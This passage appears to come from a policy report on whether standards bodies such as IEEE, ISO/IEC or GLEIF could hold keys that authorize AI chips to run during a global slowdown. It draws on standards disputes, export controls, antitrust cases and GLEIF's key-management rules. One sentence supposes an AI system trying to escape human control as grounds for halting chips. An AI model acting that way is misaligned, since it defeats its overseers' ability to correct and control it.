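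Concerns about domination continued, and in July 2007 the supervisors switched the group to one vote per company or other organization. The first vote under the new rule, to send a draft to ballot, was unanimous. The change addressed the problem of consultants paid by the same source, but it would have done less against the 20 or so Microsoft partners at the Swedish meeting, which were separate companies. IEEE approved the 802.20 standard in 2008, about two years after the suspension.

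### A quick vote after a slow inquiry

The board suspended the group in one meeting, far faster than SC 42's rules allow for a contested decision. But it had first spent several months gathering evidence, and it took another 34 days to act after its public warning. It seems to have made its main decisions at regular meetings, in June and September. A complaint that arrived on 9 June would have waited 14 weeks for the September meeting unless the chair called a special one. The chair may have been able to do so, since the 802 committee met by telephone.

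The suspension was due to expire on 1 October, but the board kept the group closed until it had approved a new chair, and work resumed about six weeks late. About 22 weeks passed between the June decision and the Dallas meeting. Buterin wants a halt of a year or more, so a late restart might not worry him, but each extra week would cost companies money.

The decision took effect at once and stayed in force during appeals. In the Office Open XML case, by contrast, ISO and IEC held back publication until the appeals were over. Kenney (2006), in *BOG Endorsement of SASB Actions*, reported that the Board of Governors, which sits above the Standards Board, unanimously endorsed the reorganization on 5 October, with conflicted members excluded. A key holder would need similar backing from its governing body.

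IEEE could enforce the suspension because it scheduled the group's meetings, granted voting rights and gave final approval to the standard. But Qualcomm and its rivals remained free to develop and sell their technology. Those who lost out gave up some influence over the standard, whereas in a chip halt they would lose their income.

### A deadlock that ended in withdrawal

Another IEEE group, task group 802.15.3a, failed the same year without any misconduct finding. It was working on ultrawideband, a technology for sending large amounts of data over short distances. Heile (2006), *withdrawal of the 802.15.3a PAR*, explains the failure and attaches the project's paperwork, which specified at least 110 megabits per second, enough for several high-definition video streams. The paperwork shows that the Standards Board first authorized the project in December 2002, and it lists an expected ballot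 date of April 2005.

The ballot never happened because neither of two competing designs could win 75% of the vote. eWeek reported that the WiMedia Alliance, led by Intel, backed one design and the UWB Forum, with the chip maker Freescale, backed the other. Bob Heile, who chaired the parent working group, wrote that one camp would have accepted a joint proposal, but the other refused and had enough votes to block progress.

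*Waikoloa TG3a Interim Meeting Minutes* (McInnis, 2006) records that the task group, which had failed to agree on a standard, met in Waikoloa, Hawaii, on 17 January 2006 and voted 71 to 4, with 10 abstentions, to recommend withdrawing the project. RCR Wireless News' *Plans for UWB standard end in acrimony* (2006) reports that both camps promised to keep selling their own technology and let the market choose. The WiMedia side had already turned to Ecma. Later that year, Ecma would also send Microsoft's file format to JTC 1.

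This decision still had to go through the working group, the 802 executive committee and the New Standards Committee, and the last two were due to consider it in March. Even after a lopsided vote, stopping a project therefore required about two months of procedure.

The ultrawideband deadlock did little harm because the companies could sell their products without a standard. That also gave the camp that refused a joint proposal little reason to compromise. If a key holder deadlocked between two readings of a safety test, no market could settle the dispute, and the side favoured by the default outcome would have no reason to compromise.

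Heile thought such collisions were becoming more common. In *Proposed action on 802.15.3a PAR withdrawal*, an email to the 802 executive committee, Heile wrote that the 75% rule made it "relatively easy to block an action", and that the leaders did not know how to deal with "voter influence through economic pressure". Such influence was difficult to prove, and nobody knew how much proof IEEE would need. Heile also asked whether acting against a faction would expose IEEE to lawsuits, which in the United States can include antitrust claims. Four months later the Standards Board suspended 802.20 anyway.

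### Embargoes on Iran and other countries

IEEE operates worldwide but is a New York corporation, so American law binds it wherever its members live. The first serious conflict over this began in the summer of 2001, when a bank flagged a transaction between IEEE and an institution in Iran. IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Treasury Department Issues Free Press Ruling* (2004) reports that IEEE began negotiating with the Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), over whether the embargo rules applied to it. IEEE's leaders decided to obey the rules while they waited for an answer.

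In January 2002 IEEE stopped giving members in embargoed countries services such as IEEE email addresses, promotion to senior membership and online access to its database, according to Miller's *IEEE restores services*. It also restricted the editing of papers written by people from those countries. More than 5,000 people signed a petition against the policy, and many of IEEE's roughly 1,700 Iranian members left.

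Unlike IEEE, the American Institute of Physics and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which were under the same law, refused to comply. On 2 April 2004 OFAC reversed its position, accepting that an exemption for informational materials covered peer review, editing and publishing. IEEE had spent more than two years enforcing limits on its members that the government then decided were unnecessary. Physics Today's *US Government Backs Off from Imposing Restrictions on Publishers* reports that an official said the ruling would apply to publishers in similar situations, though some publishers thought it left many questions open.

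IEEE restored most of the other services in October 2004. In May 2005 OFAC also cleared standards work, which IEEE's lawyers had first asked it to do in July 2004. According to a commentary on OFAC's *Case No. IA-6489* (2005), the agency accepted that working groups were collaborating to produce a written document, which made their activity a form of publishing.

This reasoning may not protect a key holder. A signature that keeps a computer running looks more like a service than a publication. The signers also could not exclude chips in sanctioned countries, because the same signatures would work everywhere. IEEE could argue that a signature posted for anyone to copy is published information, and might well succeed, but OFAC's previous answers took months or years. A cautious IEEE lawyer might advise against signing until OFAC had ruled. If IEEE followed that advice under a 3-of-3 rule, chips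 everywhere would stop.

### Eleven days in 2019

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and 68 affiliates to its Entity List. Anyone sending these companies goods, software or technical information covered by American export rules then needed a licence. IEEE (2019) warned in its guidance to volunteers that even an email or a conversation could count as a transfer, and that penalties included heavy fines and prison.

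IEEE issued its first guidance on 22 May, six days after the listing. Huawei's employees could remain members, submit papers and attend open meetings, including those on standards. In answers to members' questions on 24 May, IEEE explained that they could not review papers it had not yet accepted or join closed technical discussions. A Huawei employee could still chair a technical group, but someone else had to receive the technical submissions.

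The restrictions became widely known on 29 May, when IEEE issued a statement that Converge Digest (2019) summarized. The next day the China Computer Federation said it would suspend cooperation with IEEE's publications division, according to the Xinhua report in SiliconIndia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*. The US government clarified its rules on 31 May, and IEEE lifted the limits on editing and peer review on 2 June.

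In *A message from the IEEE President*, Moura (2019) wrote that IEEE had acted promptly to protect its volunteers from legal risk and had asked the government to clarify how far the controls applied. South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process* (2019) emphasized the backlash from Chinese scientists. The Institute (2019), IEEE's member publication, later stressed that the limits had affected only a small number of Huawei employees and that standards work had continued as usual.

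IEEE passed the speed test here, changing its behaviour within a week of an outside event and changing it back two days after the government's reply. It could move quickly because it was obeying an order and its lawyers could decide without a ballot. If a key holder responded the same way, Washington could turn its signature on or off.

The reversal was also incomplete. Under the revised answers that IEEE (2019) published on 2 June, employees of listed companies still could not take part in closed technical discussions. A body deciding whether an AI system was dangerous would hold many such discussions, because developers would not let it review their test results in public. Engineers from a listed Chinese company would have to leave the room while engineers from its American competitors stayed. China would then have little reason to trust the result, although IEEE's signature is supposed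 to be acceptable to both countries.

According to the answers, a subsidiary's employee could take part freely as an individual if the subsidiary itself was not on the list. Where organizations held the votes, IEEE applied the parent's restrictions to the subsidiary, because the parent could direct its vote. The one-vote-per-company rule that had helped rebuild 802.20 therefore made a working group more exposed to American export law.

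### The American exemption for standards work

The Commerce Department found that the restriction also hurt American companies (Federal Register, 2024). Unsure what they could legally tell competitors on the list, they stopped sharing information in international standards bodies. Those bodies came to see the United States as "a less than ideal place" for standards meetings. The department concluded that losing influence over standards was a bigger security threat than letting listed companies see some low-level technology.

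| Date | Measure | Effect on standards work |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2019 | Temporary licence | Allowed work with Huawei on 5G standards, and lasted until August 2020 after extensions |
| 18 June 2020 | First standards rule | Allowed the release of some low-level technology and software to Huawei in standards organizations |
| 9 September 2022 | Second rule | Extended the permission to many other listed companies, but left out more than 400 listed under different provisions |
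| 18 July 2024 | Third rule | Moved the permission to a general exemption, whatever the provision under which a company is listed |

The US government took just over five years and three rules to arrive at the current exemption. According to the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and “Standards-Related Activities”*, the exemption has three conditions: the release must be for a standards-related activity, the technology must be outside the control list or in one of its permitted categories, and the participants must intend to publish the resulting standard. The exemption was in force in June 2025, according to BIS's *Patents and standards-related activity*.

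SC 42's usual work easily meets these conditions. A committee that met each week to examine confidential evidence about an AI system would probably fail at least one of them, since it would not be writing a standard for publication. It might also need technical details of advanced chips, which the United States strictly controls. The US government could write another exemption for key holders, but it could also withdraw it during a crisis.

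### What a seat in Geneva changes

ISO and IEC are in Switzerland, and US law does not bind them as it binds IEEE. But ANSI and the American companies that send experts still need to know whether they may work alongside delegates from embargoed countries.

OFAC told ANSI in August 2012 that they may, and confirmed this for Iran in July 2016, according to ANSI's *OFAC Issues Further Confirmation of Its 2012 Guidance* (2016). The permission rests on the exemption for informational materials and a general licence for written publications, so it has the same weakness as IEEE's. If OFAC decided that signing for chips was a service, ANSI might have to stop administering the committee that signed.

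ISO and IEC, both based in Geneva, came under more pressure when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions within days, but neither organization expelled Russia's national body. IEEE had restricted Huawei's employees within a week of the company's trade listing. The cases differ because the sanctions on Russia did not require standards bodies to expel members, while IEEE believed that the export rules covered its own correspondence. Still, a government that wanted to exclude a rival from the decision would have found ISO and IEC less accommodating than IEEE.

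ISO and IEC can keep hostile countries in the same committee partly because their decisions rarely hurt anyone enough to make membership worth fighting over. A vote to withhold a chip signature would, and Swiss law would then matter more than it does now. The Swiss government could order a secretariat in Geneva to hand over a key, just as the American government could order IEEE to. Such an order is less likely from Switzerland because it has less to gain from controlling the world's AI chips, but countries with a great deal to gain would put it under heavy pressure.

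## American court cases on withheld approval

Bob Heile had good reason to worry in 2006 that acting against a faction would expose IEEE to lawsuits. The US Supreme Court had already decided three cases in which a company said a private association's decision had shut its product out of the market, and the company won each time.

The plaintiffs relied on the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Anyone whose business suffers from a violation can sue for three times the loss, known as treble damages, and can ask a judge for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. Courts usually judge an agreement by the rule of reason, weighing its harm to competition against its benefits. A few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, are illegal per se, whatever their benefits.

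### A gas burner without a seal

Radiant Burners, a company in Lombard, Illinois, made a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings. The American Gas Association tested burners and put a seal of approval on those that passed. In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company* (1961), a US Supreme Court case, the company alleged that it had submitted its burner twice without getting the seal, that the tests followed no objective standard, and that competitors influenced them. It also alleged that two gas utilities in the association refused to supply gas for unapproved burners, which left customers no reason to buy them.

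Radiant Burners sued the association and ten of its members, including the two utilities and six rival manufacturers. The trial court dismissed the complaint, and the appeals court agreed. It reasoned that the public had not suffered, because the company had not shown that total sales of gas burners had fallen or that customers had lost a superior product.

The Supreme Court reversed this in a short unsigned opinion with no dissent. It treated the alleged joint refusal to supply gas as illegal by its nature, so Radiant Burners did not have to show any wider harm, and the defendants could not use the company's small size as a defence.

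The ruling allowed the suit to continue but awarded no damages and left the allegations unproved. The suit began in 1957, and in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. American Gas Association* (1962) the trial court was still deciding whether a corporation could keep its lawyers' advice confidential.

This is the closest parallel to a withheld chip authorization. The chip corresponds to the burner, the signature to the seal, and the allowance inside the chip to the gas. But the utilities chose to refuse, whereas a security circuit stops the chip automatically. A plaintiff's lawyer would therefore look for the illegal agreement earlier, when the chip makers agreed to install circuits that depend on the signers. Chip makers that did so voluntarily would be in much the same position as the utilities.

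Courts have become more lenient since 1961. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court mostly limited automatic illegality to groups that have market power or control something their rivals need to compete. A body whose signature every industrial AI chip needs would have that kind of control.

The signers' one good defence would be that a halt applies to everyone, whereas Radiant Burners' competitors stood to gain from its exclusion. A halt would still affect companies unevenly, because those with many older chips that lack the circuit could keep running them and take customers from the rest. Cartels also cut a whole industry's output, so equal treatment might not persuade a judge.

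### One letter from an engineering society

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit with more than 90,000 members, publishes a boiler safety code that 46 US states had adopted. The code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when a boiler's water gets too low, to prevent an explosion. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Its new competitor Hydrolevel sold one with a short time delay, so that bubbling water would not trigger it by mistake. In early 1971 a Brooklyn gas company switched to Hydrolevel.

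According to the US Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), McDonnell & Miller vice president John James was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the chairman, T. R. Hardin, then helped draft a letter, worded to get a negative answer, that asked ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff forwarded the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply himself. He treated the reply as an "unofficial communication", so the rest of the subcommittee did not have to see it. An ASME employee signed it without checking its accuracy, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

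Hydrolevel learned of the original letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. In June 1972 ASME replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but its reply ended with a warning that James had suggested. After a newspaper reported the dispute in 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that its officials had acted properly. James's part in the original letter became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Before the trial, Hydrolevel sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

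The Court ruled 6 to 3 that ASME was liable. Five justices held that an organization is liable for what people do with its "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders reasonably believe they speak for it, even if they act only to benefit their own employer. The justices reasoned that if ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible about what its volunteers did. Chief Justice Warren Burger agreed with the result on the narrower ground that ASME had never disavowed what its members did.

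The trial judge had entered a judgment of about $7.5 million against ASME, around 60% of its annual operating budget. The appeals court found the damages excessive and ordered them recalculated. McDonnell & Miller had settled for $725,000, and Hardin's employer, an insurance company, for $75,000. Justice Lewis Powell objected in dissent that ASME, a non-profit, faced a far bigger bill than the companies that had benefited. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and Powell feared that it might stop answering them. IEEE filed a brief supporting ASME.

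Powell's fear did not come true straight away. ASME instead began publishing its answers to technical questions, which let outsiders spot a biased one.

Hydrolevel shows the risk of letting one duty officer decide, which is the quickest way to run a key holder. The officer's refusal would carry the organization's name, so the organization might be liable if the officer secretly worked for a competitor of the companies harmed by the refusal. A second reviewer, published reasons, and disclosure rules like those IEEE imposed on the 802.20 group would reduce this risk. The Court also noted that the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation reasonably supported by health or safety considerations, so a halt ordered in good faith might fare better.

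### 230 recruits and a vote on plastic pipe

The National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, publishes the National Electrical Code. At the time of the dispute, 25 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the code word for word, and 19 others had adopted it with only minor changes. The code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. In 1980 Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, asked the association to approve its product too. One of the association's professional panels agreed, despite some scientific reason to fear that burning plastic would give off toxic fumes in high-rise fires.

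The proposal then needed only a simple majority at the association's annual meeting. According to the US Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association, attend the meeting and vote against the proposal. Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, recruited 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke at the meeting.

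Plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. If all the recruits voted as planned, the other members favoured it by 390 to 164. The steel companies paid over $100,000 in expenses, or about $435 per recruit, compared with about $2,500 to join the Swedish working group on Microsoft's file format.

Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which replied that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not broken them. A jury later agreed that Allied had broken no rules and found that it had acted partly from a belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. But the jury also found that Allied had subverted the consensus process, and set Indian Head's lost profits at $3.8 million, or $11.4 million after trebling. These damages covered only the harm that the exclusion itself caused in the market, not the harm from states writing the code into law.

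Allied argued that it was immune under the *Noerr* doctrine, which comes from a 1961 case and allows companies to jointly lobby a government even if they want to hurt a competitor. Since states routinely copied the code into law, Allied claimed that packing the meeting was a form of lobbying.

The Court rejected this by 7 votes to 2. No government had given the association official authority, and many of its members had money at stake. Justice William Brennan wrote that an association "cannot validate the anticompetitive activities of its members" by adopting rules without proper safeguards against bias. The chief executives of ISO and IEC treated compliance with the rules as a sufficient answer to the Office Open XML appeals, but that answer would be much weaker in an American court.

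Allied's own lawyer conceded that the immunity would not apply if the association's rules had given steel manufacturers a veto. A key holder has a veto over the operation of every industrial chip, so its legal position would be weak if companies with a stake in the outcome could vote on how to use that veto.

Justice Byron White's dissent, which Justice Sandra Day O'Connor joined, raised the best objection. If Allied had sent no recruits and had instead persuaded the members that plastic conduit was dangerous, Indian Head would have lost just as much money. White thought Indian Head could then have brought the same suit, with a jury deciding a question of fire safety. The people who know most about a product usually work for companies that make or sell it, and such suits might stop them from speaking up.

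The majority replied that its ruling covered only interested parties who exercise decision-making power, not those who try to persuade others. If this distinction holds, an AI company could send engineers to explain to a key holder why a rival's system is dangerous, as long as the engineers did not vote. Letting companies argue but not vote would also be a sensible way to keep the key holder independent from industry.

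By the time the Court ruled, nearly eight years after the vote, the association had approved plastic conduit, first for buildings under three storeys in 1984 and then for all buildings in 1987.

### Safety as a defence

In *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedures keep out bias. This helps a standards body defend its refusal to approve a dangerous product, but it helps much less if the body argues that competition itself is dangerous.

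The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding on the theory that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not let anyone defend a restraint by arguing that competition is unreasonable.

A refusal to sign for chips could fall on either side of this line. If the signers had evidence that a particular AI system was trying to escape human control, they could present the halt as a response to a dangerous product. But the halt would also stop chips doing harmless work, such as weather forecasting. Buterin wants the pause to give the world time to prepare, which is close to saying that companies are competing too fast.

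### What the 2004 Act protects

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some protection from such suits. It has three main effects:

- Courts must judge a standards body's work by the rule of reason, so none of it is illegal per se.
- A body that has notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of its activities pays only actual damages, plus interest and costs, rather than three times the loss.
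- A body that wins can recover its legal fees if the claim was frivolous or in bad faith.

On Hydrolevel's facts, the Act could have reduced what ASME had to pay by about two-thirds. It would not have helped Allied, because it protects the organization but not the companies that take part in its work, and a company that packs a meeting with supporters still risks treble damages.

The protected work includes developing, revising and interpreting voluntary standards, and using them in conformity assessment, such as certification. A key holder could try to qualify for this protection by publishing a standard for when chips may run and treating each signature as a finding that current conditions meet it. But the standard is supposed to be voluntary, and owners have no choice if their chips stop without a signature. The Act also excludes agreements that set or restrain prices or divide up markets.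 A plaintiff could point out that halting chips would make the remaining computing power far more expensive.

The Act defines a standards body as one whose procedures provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. SC 42's slow procedures fit this definition much better than a procedure that lets a duty officer refuse approval within a week. If a body created an emergency procedure to pass the speed test, plaintiffs could therefore argue that the Act no longer applied.

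The Act's most serious gap is that it limits money damages but leaves judges free to issue injunctions. A cloud company could ask a federal judge to order IEEE to sign while the case went on. Judges are reluctant to force a defendant to act before trial, but they can do so within days, and IEEE, as a New York corporation, would have to comply. Under a 3-of-3 rule, the other two bodies could still keep the chips off, but an American court would then control IEEE's key.

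### The subscribers' suit against a slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

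*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes the evidence in the complaint. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The complaint also cites a July statement, signed by senior employees of several leading AI companies, about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

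The plaintiffs will have to prove that these statements amounted to an agreement, not just a shared opinion. The July statement called on the government to support a global slowdown, so the companies can argue that it was lobbying, which *Noerr* protects.

The plaintiffs accept much of this distinction. They object to private agreement among competitors, not to a company slowing down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. An arrangement in which AI companies voluntarily bought chips that stop working without three signatures would be open to the same complaint, even if the signers were independent.

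Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the US government to mediate or at least enable talks between the companies, through a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman thought safety work did not have to wait for a waiver. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

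Guidance would help with talks about safety testing, where the main fear is an investigation by the Justice Department or the FTC. It would do much less for a key holder, because regulators can promise not to bring a case but cannot stop a private party from suing. Private parties brought the subscribers' suit and all three Supreme Court cases.

### Whether a statute or treaty could protect the signers

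Congress could pass a full exemption, and it has passed similar measures before. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence or an emergency. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. The government used this provision in 2020 to let competitors coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic.

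A stronger version would require every industrial AI chip to check the signatures and would name the signers. Chip makers would then be obeying the law, and the signers would have the official authority that the fire association lacked.

The US Constitution limits how much power Congress can give to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a telephone subsidy that a private company helps run, because a federal agency keeps the final say. If an American agency could overrule a signer's refusals, the signer would probably survive a court challenge, but it would no longer be independent of the American government.

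An American statute would also protect the signers only in the United States. Companies that lost money could still sue them under the competition laws of the European Union, India or any other country where the chips had stopped working. A treaty could solve this if every member country granted the same immunity and recognized the same signers. The treaty would probably still need a law from Congress to take effect in the United States, because American courts do not enforce every treaty directly.

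ISO and IEC could not simply claim the immunity of intergovernmental organizations, because their members are national bodies, not states. The Supreme Court held in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) that even organizations that qualify have no broader immunity than foreign governments, whose immunity has an exception for commercial activity. The treaty would therefore have to cover the signatures explicitly and bar injunctions as well as damages.

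Such immunity would leave the victims of a mistaken halt with nobody to sue. The United States faced a similar problem with vaccines in 1986, when it limited lawsuits against manufacturers and created a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines. Governments could set up a fund for wrongful halts. But a year without most of the world's AI chips would cost far more than vaccine injuries do, so governments would probably have to cap the payments and leave much of the loss with the companies.

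## Registries and certificates: who issues and who revokes

A treaty could name three signers and protect them from lawsuits, but someone in each body would still have to issue its signature every week. Many standards already depend on someone issuing a code, a certificate or, in one case, a digital signature, and the committee that wrote the standard usually leaves that job to others.

### Addresses for network hardware

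Every Wi-Fi card and Ethernet port has a hardware address, usually 48 bits long, which other devices on the same network use to send it data. Two devices with the same address can disrupt each other's connections, so IEEE's Registration Authority helps manufacturers avoid duplicates by selling them blocks of addresses. IEEE's *MAC Address Block Large (MA-L)* explains that a large block comes with a 24-bit prefix that identifies the buyer. The buyer fills in the other 24 bits, which allows about 16.8 million addresses. The IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical rules, notes that block holders manage the assignments within their blocks.

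*OUI Registry Restructuring* (Parsons, 2013) describes the Registration Authority as operating under the IEEE Standards Association's Board of Governors, with a committee overseeing its technical work. ISO and IEC recognize the Registration Authority as the worldwide provider of this service. Companies apply and the office issues blocks of identifiers without a ballot of engineers. IEEE can therefore run a dependable routine service, which is the easier half of the speed test.

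The office checks very little. According to IEEE's *MAC Address Block Medium (MA-M)*, a company that wants another block sends a letter on its own letterhead promising not to ship products with addresses from the new block until it has nearly used up the old one. The promise protects the supply of addresses and has nothing to do with product safety.

It is unclear whether IEEE could take back a block from a company that broke this promise, but doing so would not stop the company's devices from working. The manufacturer stores the address in the device at the factory, and the network never checks it with IEEE. The most IEEE could do is refuse to sell the company more blocks and remove it from the public list, so that anyone who looked up one of its addresses would find no name. Devices also work with addresses that IEEE never issued, such as the random ones many phones generate for each Wi-Fi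 network to protect their owners' privacy. A chip in Buterin's scheme, by contrast, would need a fresh message from the issuer to keep running.

### ISO and IEC's rules for issuers

ISO and IEC appoint a registration authority when a standard relies on unique codes. Under the ISO/IEC *Directives*, the committee that writes the standard supervises the registration authority but may not "participate or get involved in providing the registration services".

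The committee first resolves that the standard needs a registration authority. It then publishes its criteria, invites applications and scores them. The technical management board votes on the committee's choice, and a second board also votes if the applicant wants to charge fees, which may not exceed its costs. The chosen applicant signs a contract with the Geneva office, and ISO or IEC normally cannot publish the standard until the applicant has signed. ISO and IEC pay nothing towards the service. They acknowledge that appointing a single issuer creates a "de facto monopoly situation".

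The registration authority reports to the committee once a year on its work and any complaints. The committee can recommend an audit or, in severe cases, ending the contract. It must not hear appeals in disputes between users and the registration authority, because that might suggest that ISO or IEC is responsible for the service.

A weekly chip signature is not a unique code, so these rules would not strictly apply to it. But they show how ISO and IEC would probably approach the job, with SC 42 writing a standard for chip authorizations and another organization signing the authorizations. Applicants must show that they have enough money to cover their liability, which that organization would struggle to do because no non-profit could cover the losses from a mistaken worldwide halt. Annual reports would also be a weak check, since 52 signatures would go out between reports, although the Geneva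 office can ask for more reports.

The rules let ISO hold a key itself only if no suitable outside organization exists. The technical management board can then give the work to the chief executive's office, which at ISO means the secretary-general's staff. These permanent employees would hold the key and could act within a day, but SC 42's 45 countries would have no direct part in the decision.

### How regulators took over the company code

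The collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008 showed how hard it was for banks and regulators to work out which companies owed money to which. ISO wrote a standard, ISO 17442, for the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that identifies each company in financial transactions.

ISO's financial services committee also chose an issuer, in a one-month vote between SWIFT, the cooperative that carries messages between banks, and an association of national numbering agencies. WatersTechnology's *Swift Wins ISO Vote for RA Role* reports that SWIFT won.

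SWIFT never took on the role on those terms. In spring 2012 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 group of large economies, asked ISO to delete the registration authority from the standard. Global Custodian's *FSB Recommends Combined Command for LEIs* reports that the aim was to avoid conflict between separate governance systems run by ISO and the FSB. ISO revised the draft and sent it to its members for a 30-day ballot.

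There were political reasons too. SWIFT's partner in the project was DTCC, an American company that processes securities trades. A-Team Insight's *Swift Struggles to Stay in the Game as FSB Favours Federated Approach* quotes Chris Pickles of the telecoms company BT, who supported the FSB's plan, asking whether Russia would want "a US organisation to be the only issuer" of codes to its financial firms.

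The FSB's *A Global Legal Entity Identifier for Financial Markets* (2012) sets out the system that replaced ISO's. A committee of regulators has "ultimate power and authority" over it. The committee can take back any power it delegates, remove directors of the foundation that runs the central system, and make the final decision on which standards the system uses. Standards bodies such as ISO can write new standards, provided they include the regulators' requirements. Local organizations register the companies.

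The FSB wanted local organizations partly because governments feared that a registry in one country might refuse to serve another. It recommended that users should still be able to rely on a local organization that was cut off from the rest of the system, at least for domestic transactions. A chip scheme would have to prevent this, because a halt would fail if chips could keep running on a local approval.

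The G20 asked the FSB for a plan in November 2011. According to GLEIF, the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, the regulators' committee began work in January 2013 and the FSB approved nominees for the foundation's first board a year later. GLEIF is a Swiss foundation with an operating office in Frankfurt. Setting it up took a little over two years, with strong support from the G20 and no one expecting to lose much money from a company code.

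### GLEIF's root keys

GLEIF also runs a digital version of the code, the verifiable LEI. This signed credential lets a company, or a person acting for it, prove its identity online. A bank that receives a contract could use it to check that the signature belongs to the customer's finance director.

The whole system depends on one root identifier, which GLEIF controls with several secret keys. GLEIF (2022) describes how to create it, and GLEIF's *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework Technical Requirements Part 1* (2026) sets the current security rules. Together they work roughly like this:

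1. GLEIF lists the people who will control the root. Each has a separate key, so nobody holds the whole thing. GLEIF must also guard against losing too many of them at once, for example by restricting joint travel.
2. These people meet in a live, recorded session, such as a video call. They check each other's identity documents, and each signs a one-off test message to prove control of a key.
3. Each person prepares two pairs of keys, one for use now and one for later. The group publishes the current public keys but only a digital fingerprint of the next ones.
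4. A leader sets the threshold, meaning how many signatures it takes to act for GLEIF. Some people's signatures can count for more than others. Everyone checks the founding record and signs it.
5. At least five servers, called witnesses, confirm the record. They do the same for every later change to the root.
6. The root approves two lower identifiers, one for GLEIF's own use and one for dealing with outside issuers. GLEIF uses the second to approve the issuers, which then give credentials to companies.

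The fingerprints in step 3 protect GLEIF if its current keys are stolen. To change its keys, GLEIF reveals the next set, which anyone can check against the fingerprint it published earlier. It then publishes a fingerprint of the set after that. A thief who has only the current keys cannot make this change, so GLEIF can lock the thief out.

If a thief captured the next keys as well, GLEIF could not recover the root. It would have to abandon the identifier and publish a new one. The 2022 rules list places to publish it, including the *Financial Times*, the *South China Morning Post* and *American Banker*. Publishing a replacement would not work for chips with a public key built permanently into the silicon, because that key cannot be changed. Chip designers could still copy GLEIF's use of fingerprints. A chip that stored the fingerprint of the signers' next key could accept a replacement for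 a stolen one, if it had somewhere secure to record the change.

The current rules also protect the keys from physical attack. Each root key must be kept in secure hardware in a different place from the others. GLEIF should replace its signing keys at least every two years but no more than once every six months, on an unpredictable schedule. The key holders must keep the time and place of each replacement secret until it is done.

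#### Keeping one country from taking control

The number of witnesses in any one country, on any one continent or with any one web-hosting company must be smaller than the number needed to confirm a change. If four of five witnesses had to confirm a change, for example, no country could host more than three. GLEIF also keeps a link to the root's public log on ten servers in nine countries, including Finland, Brazil, China and the United States.

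A key holder for AI chips could use almost all of this. GLEIF's rules show how each of the three signers could spread its own control across people and places, so that a government that raided one office would not get enough keys to sign.

But these limits apply to servers, and a court could still give orders to GLEIF's directors and staff. GLEIF also keeps the names of its key holders secret. This makes them harder to threaten or bribe, but secrecy would be difficult to defend in a body that could halt the world's AI chips, because the public would not know who had refused to sign or whether any key holder had a stake in an AI company.

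### Ninety business days

Under GLEIF's *Qualified vLEI Issuer Identifier Governance Framework and vLEI Credential Framework* (2026), GLEIF can withdraw an issuer's authority if the issuer fails its annual review, does not fix the problems found, breaks its agreement, closes, or lets its own LEI lapse. The issuer must then stop issuing credentials immediately, and its customers have a grace period of up to 90 days to find another issuer. GLEIF's *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework v4.0 Glossary* (2026) defines a "day" as a business day both in Frankfurt and where the issuer is based, so a full 90-day grace period lasts at least 18 weeks.

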